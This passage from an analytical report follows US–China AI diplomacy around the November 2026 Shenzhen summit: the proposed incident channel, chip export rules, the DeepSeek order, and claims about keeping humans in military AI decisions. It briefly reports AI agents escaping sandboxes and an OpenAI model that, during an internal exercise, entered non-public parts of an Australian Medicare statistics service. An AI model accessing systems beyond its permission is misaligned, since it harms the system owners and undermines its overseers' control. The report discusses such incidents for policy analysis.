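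The two countries could share voluntary technical standards despite their different laws. If engineers from both countries agreed on a good way to test whether a sandbox can hold an agent, American companies could adopt the test without a federal law. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish how they approach incorporating international standards, and it leaves room for this one because, according to a California Assembly analysis, it does not prescribe any particular standards. Chinese regulators could add the same test to their mandatory assessment. Both countries would then be checking the same thing, though they would still enforce it very differently.

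The legal scholar Gilad Abiri separated the two subjects in a similar way in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in Caixin on 24 November 2026. He called the September agreement a good first step but noted that a notification mechanism works only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and he thought an idea that had become American policy stood in the way. On this account, the obstacle was American policy more than the difference between the two systems.

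The claim about the incident channel is much weaker. Both governments endorsed it in September, when nearly all of these rules were already in place. Governments can also warn each other without regulating AI in the same way, just as countries with very different nuclear regulators joined the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

The main problem was that both countries lacked a rule requiring developers to tell their own government when an agent breaks into someone else's systems, wherever the victim is. Neither country would fix this by copying the other's rules. If the United States copied China's reporting rules, an American developer would still have no clear duty to report that its agents had damaged a Chinese company. If China copied SB 53, Chinese developers would have to report little short of death, injury or enormous damage.

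China's CAC could add that duty by amending its reporting rules, and Washington could ask for it in the voluntary accord or make it law. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple early notice followed by a fuller report, which is close to what China already requires of hacked companies. SB 53 allows California to accept reports under a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

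The differences made a substantive agreement harder to write. Chinese officials were used to a graded scale and reporting deadlines of a few hours, while the main American law had a very high threshold for reporting and usually allowed 15 days. The US government could have promised to quickly share whatever it knew about an incident, but it would have needed to impose a new duty on companies before it could promise to find out within hours.

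## 1 to 18 November 2026: new restrictions and lower expectations

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips. Technology competition had already been a general reason in October to doubt that the two governments would agree on much, and the new rule gave Beijing a specific grievance.

### The chip rule

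Export controls already kept Chinese companies from freely buying the most advanced American chips, but they could still use these chips over the internet by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rule is meant to prevent this workaround, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in the export rules. That is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a company would use to train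 a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading its Chinese customers across several sites.

Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because the US government sees a high risk that smugglers will move them on to China. Buyers with an American parent company can qualify for an exemption.

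The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit, but it left some room for bargaining. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days to get a licence, and the department was accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also formally scrapped most of a Biden administration plan to license chip exports worldwide, so it did not tighten controls in every respect.

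BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The Treasury's role matters for the AI dialogue because the department, which Bessent runs, was offering Beijing a line for warnings about AI while writing a rule to cut off Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

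The rule's timing may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with the talks. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress would closely scrutinise the administration's handling of chips leaking to China. The administration was also divided over how far to restrict Chinese access, according to *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (Scott, 2026). Chinese negotiators who already distrusted American motives had little reason to interpret the timing that way.

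Beijing responded on 17 November. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, but it also asked the Americans to return to consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

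Neither ministry linked the rule to the AI dialogue. This was consistent with September, when Beijing accepted the incident channel even though the Americans had kept chip controls out of the talks. The rule therefore did not block an agreement on warnings, but it probably made Chinese officials less willing to share anything sensitive.

### The DeepSeek order

The other restriction that Chinese media complained about was published before November. On 6 November a Global Times article, republished as People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), said the US government had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese company DeepSeek "just days before" an internet conference in Wuzhen that week. The order's cover gives a release date of 24 July, and the Department of Homeland Security published it on 20 October, according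 to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). People who made forecasts in early October would still not have known about it.

The official notice, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, as well as other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, unless they obtain an exception. DHS is mainly worried that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the intelligence services broad access to private companies' systems. It also warns that the models themselves may contain malware.

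The order is narrower than some headlines implied. Private businesses and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order also does not cite the American accusations of distillation. China's foreign ministry nevertheless said that Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far, much the same answer as it later gave on chips.

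An order about government purchases has little bearing on whether one government should warn the other about an escaped agent. But it could complicate joint testing of models, because a civilian agency might need an exception to run DeepSeek's models on its own systems.

Most of the People's Daily article was about continued cooperation between companies. In October, for instance, an AI body at the Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, announced new projects from OpenAI and Alibaba. Alibaba's project provides isolated environments for running AI agents, similar to the sandbox work Sheehan wanted officials to discuss. American and Chinese engineers could evidently share some safety tools without an agreement between their governments.

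### A three-way meeting with Russia

Trump and Xi would now hold a three-way meeting with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, as well as their two-way meeting.

On 11 November the South China Morning Post reported that officials from the United States, China and Russia had been discussing an agenda for several weeks. They were focusing on subjects where agreement seemed possible, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control. Lavrentyeva (2026), in *Россия, США и Китай обсуждают контроль над ИИ в сфере ядерных вооружений*, relayed the report on the Russian state news site Vesti and added that, according to the newspaper's sources, one possible result was an agreement on controlling such uses of AI. Choi Heon-gyu (2026), in *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의*, reported the discussions for Newspim on the same day.

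This was largely new to the public debate. The October speakers had discussed incidents, model testing and whether arms control suited AI, but had hardly mentioned nuclear command. The Economist had touched on it in September, when it expected Trump and Xi to reaffirm the Lima commitment to human control. If the talks had been going on for several weeks by 11 November, officials were probably already working on the subject during the October debate.

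According to Sullivan, Russia's objections had helped to slow the Lima commitment. Including Russia would remove that obstacle if Putin accepted the same words as Xi, but it also gave Russia the power to block the text.

The subject of AI in nuclear command also avoided China's usual objection to three-way nuclear talks. EconoTimes' *Trump to Discuss Nuclear Arms Reduction at Shenzhen Summit With Xi, Putin* (2026) noted on 17 November that Beijing argues it has no fair basis for negotiating with the United States and Russia because it has far fewer weapons. That is a reasonable objection to equal cuts, but not to a rule that a human must make the decision to launch, which would apply equally to a country with 600 warheads and one with 5,000.

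AI was far from certain to come up at the three-way talks. The White House said they would focus on nuclear proliferation, according to *Trump-Xi-Putin trilateral meeting at APEC* (2026), an Al Jazeera report of 14 November. Trump planned to bring up cuts in nuclear arsenals. New START, the treaty that had capped American and Russian long-range weapons, had lapsed in February. On the day of the meeting, Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, still expected it to cover nuclear arms, Ukraine and the Middle East. The idea that AI was a leading subject rested on the South China Morning Post's unnamed sources.

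Even a success might not have produced a substantive agreement. If the three leaders had merely repeated the Lima sentence, they would have added Russia's support without specifying what each military had to do. A stronger text might, for example, have required an officer to check any AI-generated missile warning before it reached the people who could order a launch. No nuclear text would have settled how Washington and Beijing should warn each other about an escaped agent.

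### What was still undefined on 17 November

Two days before the summit, the public record on the incident channel had hardly grown since September. EconoTimes reviewed it that day and found that Bessent had described the line's purpose but that neither government had explained how it would work. Set against the requirements for a substantive agreement, the position was as follows:

| | What the governments had said publicly | What was still missing |
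|---|---|---|
| Text | Matching September passages that promised a channel | Agreed rules for using it |
| Duty | Either side should be able to report a serious incident involving its models | Whether it must do so, and which incidents count |
| Time | Warnings should be prompt, and the next round of talks was due in November | A deadline for warnings, an opening date for the channel and a separate date for the talks |
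| Responsibility | Bessent spoke for the American side | An office in each capital to staff the line |
| Response | The channel should help to prevent misunderstandings | What either side should do after an alert |

In the same article, EconoTimes described an incident that shows how much the missing definition mattered. In June, during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare health system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened records tied to individual patients.

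If something similar happened to a Chinese health service, it would be unclear whether Washington had to tell Beijing. The harm might be slight, but a foreign AI system would have entered a government's computers without permission, and Chinese officials might well suspect espionage. The governments had not said whether they preferred an alert threshold based on damage, which would probably exclude the case, or one based on the risk of misunderstanding, which would include it.

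The negotiators may have settled more than this in private. But Bessent was due to join the AI dialogue on the sidelines of the APEC meetings, which left little time to resolve anything still in dispute.

### The last forecasts

The last forecasts before Shenzhen were mostly about overall US–China relations. On 15 November The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reported that observers had "low expectations for big changes". Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a former China adviser to President Barack Obama, told The New York Times that Beijing wanted to prolong the "fragile stability" for as long as it could. A government with that aim would avoid a public quarrel and might welcome a small result on AI, but would have little reason to push for a difficult one.

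The Business Times also said that Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November complicated matters. He had been perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington for selling AI hardware to China. Members of Congress who wanted a harder line were using the scandal around him to push three bills that would further restrict technology exports. This mattered much more for the wider argument over chips than for the incident channel.

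Trade had meanwhile become a higher priority than AI. On 18 November Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, quoted Scott Kennedy, the Washington analyst who had seen a lack of leadership in September. Kennedy now thought the most important issue was what it would take to extend the trade truce, due to expire on 10 January. He added that the leaders might negotiate up to that deadline instead of reaching a settlement in Shenzhen. Expectations for trade were also low, as a senior American official had already ruled out further progress on the Board of Trade's tariff cuts, according to Scott.

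Forecasts for the three-way meeting were more divided. Simon Mabon of Lancaster University expected "pretty impressive photo-ops" and bombastic rhetoric from Trump, but did not think the three leaders could end the wars in Ukraine or Iran. Goldstein (2026), in *What Trump Can Get Out of the Trilateral Shenzhen Summit*, thought they could make tangible progress on several subjects. Newspim's previews led with the meeting in Choi's *트럼프·시진핑·푸틴의 만남* (2026) on 15 November and Choi's *각국 정상들 속속 집결 18일 개막* (2026) two days later, but neither headline contained a prediction about AI.

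The mood was gloomier than in October, but it is unclear whether this was because people had become more pessimistic about AI. The reasons were also more concrete. In October, Lewis had talked about different perceptions of risk and missing data, whereas the November previews focused on new chip curbs and a truce about to expire. Kyle Chan did sound a little more guarded in EconoTimes' article than he had at Brookings, and warned that distrust could hold back cooperation.

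The most specific late report on AI was rather encouraging. The Washington Post, as relayed by Scott, said the proposals under consideration included joint testing of advanced models and a direct line for reporting incidents. Joint testing would go well beyond the exchange of best practices that officials had discussed before. But it would also require Trump to accept some of the integration he had rejected in September, so there was good reason to doubt it would survive the negotiations.

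Trump and Xi also expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, so finishing anything in Shenzhen was less urgent than it had seemed. As in May, they could leave the hard decisions to a later meeting.

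## 19 November 2026 and after: what Shenzhen produced on AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on the afternoon of 19 November. In the readout that Xinhua published the same afternoon, Xi's remarks on AI take up one sentence. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and make sure that AI always stays under human control. AI was the last subject he raised, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud.

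In television interviews, Trump and Bessent described agreements that went further, on "minimum guardrails" and on military AI. The Chinese readout includes neither.

### What Beijing put on record

Xi had said more about AI in September. Xinhua's readout of the Washington talks included three sentences on it, in which he said the two governments could continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and work together against misuse. He also said the two countries should play to their strengths and not guard against each other, presumably a mild complaint about export controls. The November readout mentions neither the dialogue nor misuse, and it has no such complaint about AI, even though the new American chip rule took effect that day.

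A shorter passage does not prove that the leaders agreed on less. The September readout also left out the incident channel, which Beijing confirmed two days later in a separate list. But it did include the dialogue, and with the next round due in November, Beijing had at least as much reason to mention the dialogue this time.

Xi's sentence is also ambiguous in Chinese, because his word for safety, *anquan*, means security too. An AI agent that escapes from a test is an *anquan* risk, and so are foreign hackers and widespread political rumours. Each government can therefore interpret the sentence as being about its own worries.

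The readout records one joint commitment, to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", the formula both sides had used since May. Xi said the important thing was to act on what the leaders had already agreed, and that their teams had to keep communicating. The leaders had already agreed on the incident channel, so it would fit easily into such a plan. But the readout gives no contents, authors or date for the plan.

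According to the same readout, Trump said the two countries should cooperate more on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". This is Beijing's version of his words, and it fits poorly with his remark in September that he would rather not integrate American and Chinese efforts. Xinhua used his preferred term when reporting his remarks and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. This matched the position of China's foreign ministry on 26 September, when a spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American term but did not adopt it.

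### The "minimum guardrails"

Trump is the only source for the reported agreement on guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article on a financial news site, traces it to an interview he gave NBC on 19 November. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and agreed that they were both very interested in it. He said they thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant.

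The headline makes this sound firmer than it was. Trump described a shared interest and a shared opinion but named no rule that either government would adopt. His exact wording is also uncertain, because the article's quotations read like text translated into another language and back.

So nobody can say what the guardrails cover. Trump may have been thinking of human control, the incident channel or testing models before release, all of which Bessent had expected to come up. Trump said the same day that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow it. The two remarks are consistent, since a minimum guardrail need not be strong regulation, but together they leave little room for anything that would bind American companies.

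Trump's language on the subject had still changed slightly. In May he had called guardrails "a little hard" to propose, and in September he had pointed to the Justice Department. He now said that some shared minimum would be good. This could matter if he told his officials to work out what the minimum should be, but he did not tell NBC that he had.

Trump also discussed super intelligence in a live Fox News interview from Shenzhen, which the White House publicised in *ICYMI* (2026). Fox broadcast it on the night of 18 November in the United States, already the 19th in Shenzhen, so he probably gave it before he met Xi. That makes it poor evidence of what they agreed.

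The two governments' accounts of AI at the summit compare as follows:

| | American account | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump: both leaders think a minimum would be good, but they did not define it | No mention of guardrails. Xi: the two countries should guard against AI safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent: both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi: AI should always stay under human control. No mention of the military |
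| Further cooperation | Trump: no strong regulation of the technology | Trump: the two countries should cooperate more on super intelligence |
| AI dialogue | Bessent, nine days earlier: the summit would advance it | No mention |
| Incident channel | Bessent, nine days earlier: the two sides had agreed to set it up | No mention |

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about the summit on 20 November, after he had returned to Washington. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI, and he counted it among the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He put the agreement in three ways, using "SI" for super intelligence:

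- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different commitments. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because the crew may have only seconds to react. The first version would forbid this, unless switching the gun on beforehand counts as human involvement. The other two would probably allow it, since a single defensive shot is unlikely to count as a major operation. The third would even allow a commander to launch a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, because a human was involved in the launch.

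The difference is even clearer in cyber operations. An AI agent inside an enemy's network may make thousands of small decisions in an hour, far more than any officer could review. Taken literally, the first version would rule out such agents, while the third would only require somebody to approve the operation at the start. The US government was reportedly preparing Mythos for offensive cyber work, so it probably had something closer to the third version in mind.

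"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who takes five seconds to approve a computer's list of targets. People were involved throughout the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship that spring, so a boarding would have complied with all three of Bessent's versions. A senior analyst prevented it because they had enough time and knowledge to doubt the chatbot's report. A more useful rule would therefore require that the person deciding have the time and information to check, and the authority to refuse.

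Both militaries could probably accept Bessent's words without changing any of their weapons. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China defined the autonomous weapons it was worried about so narrowly that hardly any weapon a military would want to buy fits the definition. A weapon had to have several features at once, including that nobody could stop it after launch and that it could learn and extend its own abilities. The Pentagon's 2023 policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require an operator to approve every shot. Reuters also reported that the agreement included "other safeguards", without describing them.

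Either side's compliance would be difficult to check, because the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or act without it, depending on its software.

### Whether Beijing agreed to the military commitment

The Chinese readout does not confirm Bessent's statement, and Reuters quoted no Chinese official in support of it. Xi's sentence about human control could be taken to include weapons, but he had said much the same about AI in general in September, when nobody announced a military agreement. Bessent may have applied Xi's general principle to the armed forces, or the leaders may have discussed weapons and Beijing preferred to leave that out of the readout.

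The events of May suggest that something was probably said. Bessent announced a dialogue on CNBC that month, and Beijing eventually confirmed it but described its purpose very differently. His latest announcement may likewise have been right that there was an understanding but less reliable about its content.

Unlike the Lima commitment of 2024, this one did not appear in both governments' readouts. As Bessent described it, it is broader than Lima's, covering conventional forces and perhaps cyber operations as well as nuclear weapons, but weaker, because it asks only for human involvement rather than human control. Beijing was also slow to accept Lima's narrower wording, which is a reason to be careful about assuming it accepted a much wider commitment in Shenzhen.

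Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the commitment would work. It was also unclear who would be responsible for it. Bessent runs the Treasury, which has no military weapons, and none of the four Chinese officials Xinhua named as attending the meeting came from the armed forces. The two militaries could write more detailed rules into the memorandum on crisis communication that Beijing's September list had promised, but Bessent did not link the commitment to the memorandum in the remarks Reuters reported.

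### The declaration with Putin

Trump, Xi and Putin then held the first three-way talks between leaders of their countries. They met for more than an hour, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), and issued a short joint declaration.

The declaration, which appears in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), contains nothing about AI. It has four numbered points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. In the last point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

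The three countries had already endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, together with Britain and France. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and Putin soon raised the alert level of his nuclear forces. Such a principle evidently does little by itself to stop a government from using its nuclear weapons as a threat.

The planned dialogue is more interesting because Beijing has resisted three-way nuclear talks, though the declaration leaves out the cuts that Beijing mainly objected to. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not specify which officials will take part.

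The declaration does not mention AI in nuclear command and control, although officials had reportedly discussed it for several weeks. The declaration covers petroleum and the International Criminal Court, so lack of space does not explain the omission. Russia may have objected, as it had to similar wording before 2024, or the leaders may have discussed the subject without agreeing on a sentence. Bessent's military commitment may also have grown out of those discussions after the three-way version failed. That would explain why a meeting that officials had expected to deal with trade and AI incidents produced an agreement on weapons, but nobody involved has said that this is what happened.

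The declaration did not add Russia to the Lima commitment. The new dialogue could still take up the matter, since a false missile warning from an AI system is a nuclear risk.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent had told an audience in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He again mentioned the incident channel and the planned exchanges on model testing and human judgment.

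Of these subjects, only human judgment clearly appeared in the two governments' accounts of the summit. Neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions an exchange on testing, let alone the joint testing that The Washington Post had said was under consideration.

It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng, who had handled the September talks, were both in Shenzhen, where He attended the leaders' meeting. They could have discussed AI there without announcing it. September's texts required only that the round take place in or by November, so officials could also have held it in the eleven days left after the summit.

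The incident channel was in much the same position. Neither the readout nor the Reuters report gives a date for opening the channel, or the threshold or staffing details that EconoTimes had found missing two days before the summit. Bessent had proposed the channel and was listing the trip's achievements to CNBC, so he would have had good reason to mention any of these details if officials had settled them. Reuters reports him talking about military AI instead, which suggests that there was little new to announce about incidents. This evidence is indirect, and the governments might have kept draft rules confidential while they finished them.

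Gilad Abiri, writing five days after the summit, also still treated the September agreement as the first step on incidents.

On this evidence, the Shenzhen summit did not produce a substantive agreement on AI. The leaders publicly added general language about human control and guardrails, and one American official added a military commitment whose scope varied from sentence to sentence, but none of this required either government to send a warning.

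Trump told Xi at the start of the meeting that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the remark as a sign of their warmth. An incident channel would be most useful when that warmth is not enough, for example in the hours before either leader has heard about an escaped agent, or after one of them has left office.

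### How much they settled on trade and chips

The leaders did not settle much on trade either. Bessent called their trade discussion "robust" but gave no specifics. As officials had warned before the trip, the leaders did not finalise the tariff cuts under negotiation.

The Board of Trade held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry said a working group on agriculture would meet soon. But the incident channel had no known staff eight weeks after the leaders agreed to create it.

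BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain the tariff truce, while Reuters expected them to decide its future in December. Both reports could be true if the leaders only promised to observe the truce until it expires on 10 January. Reuters is the more reliable source on whether they extended it.

Bessent said Trump had made no concession on advanced chips. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence. Bessent said they were ordering few because China was trying to build its own, which he thought were probably many years behind. He also argued that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In September he had also wanted Beijing to help with such dangers through the alerts.

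Bessent saw no contradiction between this rivalry and the military commitment, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He was right that two competitors can both want a human to approve a major attack, since neither gains much from letting a computer start a war. The same reasoning supports a duty to warn about accidents, but he did not make that argument in the remarks Reuters reported.

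In September the two governments published figures for tariffs and coal but almost no details on AI, which made AI look unusually difficult. In November they announced few details on anything, so the weak result on AI was partly due to the summit postponing most decisions, and not only to problems specific to AI.

The White House presented the trip as an economic success. Its summary, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), began by describing the billions that Trump had secured during his four days in the Philippines and China.

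### The verdicts after the summit

Most early verdicts were about US–China relations as a whole. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted the warmest, which came from Chinese observers. They said Trump's positive signals could sustain the improvement in relations and create more room for the two governments to work together, provided that they treated each other as equals and managed their differences. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump had praised Shenzhen as "immaculate" and said he had looked closely at its roads and roadside guardrails. The observers' assessment was close to what Xi had said in the meeting, so it is better evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send than of what the summit achieved.

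George Chen of The Asia Group, who was in Shenzhen for a business meeting, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with "something relatively easy" to show results and build trust. Trump also had a political reason to ask for farm purchases after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Chen had likewise argued in September that anything substantive on AI would have to wait for trust. By his reasoning farm trade should have moved first, but the leaders announced no new purchases.

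Other assessments were more sceptical. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington would test the détente. Ng reported that the disputes over technology remained unresolved despite the hand-holding and the hug. The Associated Press thought the three-way meeting could be either a turning point in world history or "a quickly forgotten photo op".

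Judgments specifically about AI were rarer. Udinmwen's article opened with the wry remark that China and the United States had finally agreed on something, but its headline criticized the lack of explanation of how the military commitment would work. Both reactions were fair. It is encouraging if two rival governments want humans to decide on major attacks, even if they only say so in general terms. But the commitment will have little practical effect until they explain which decisions it covers and what the human has to do.

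Bessent said he was approaching the leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in mid-December, with "a very realistic point of view".
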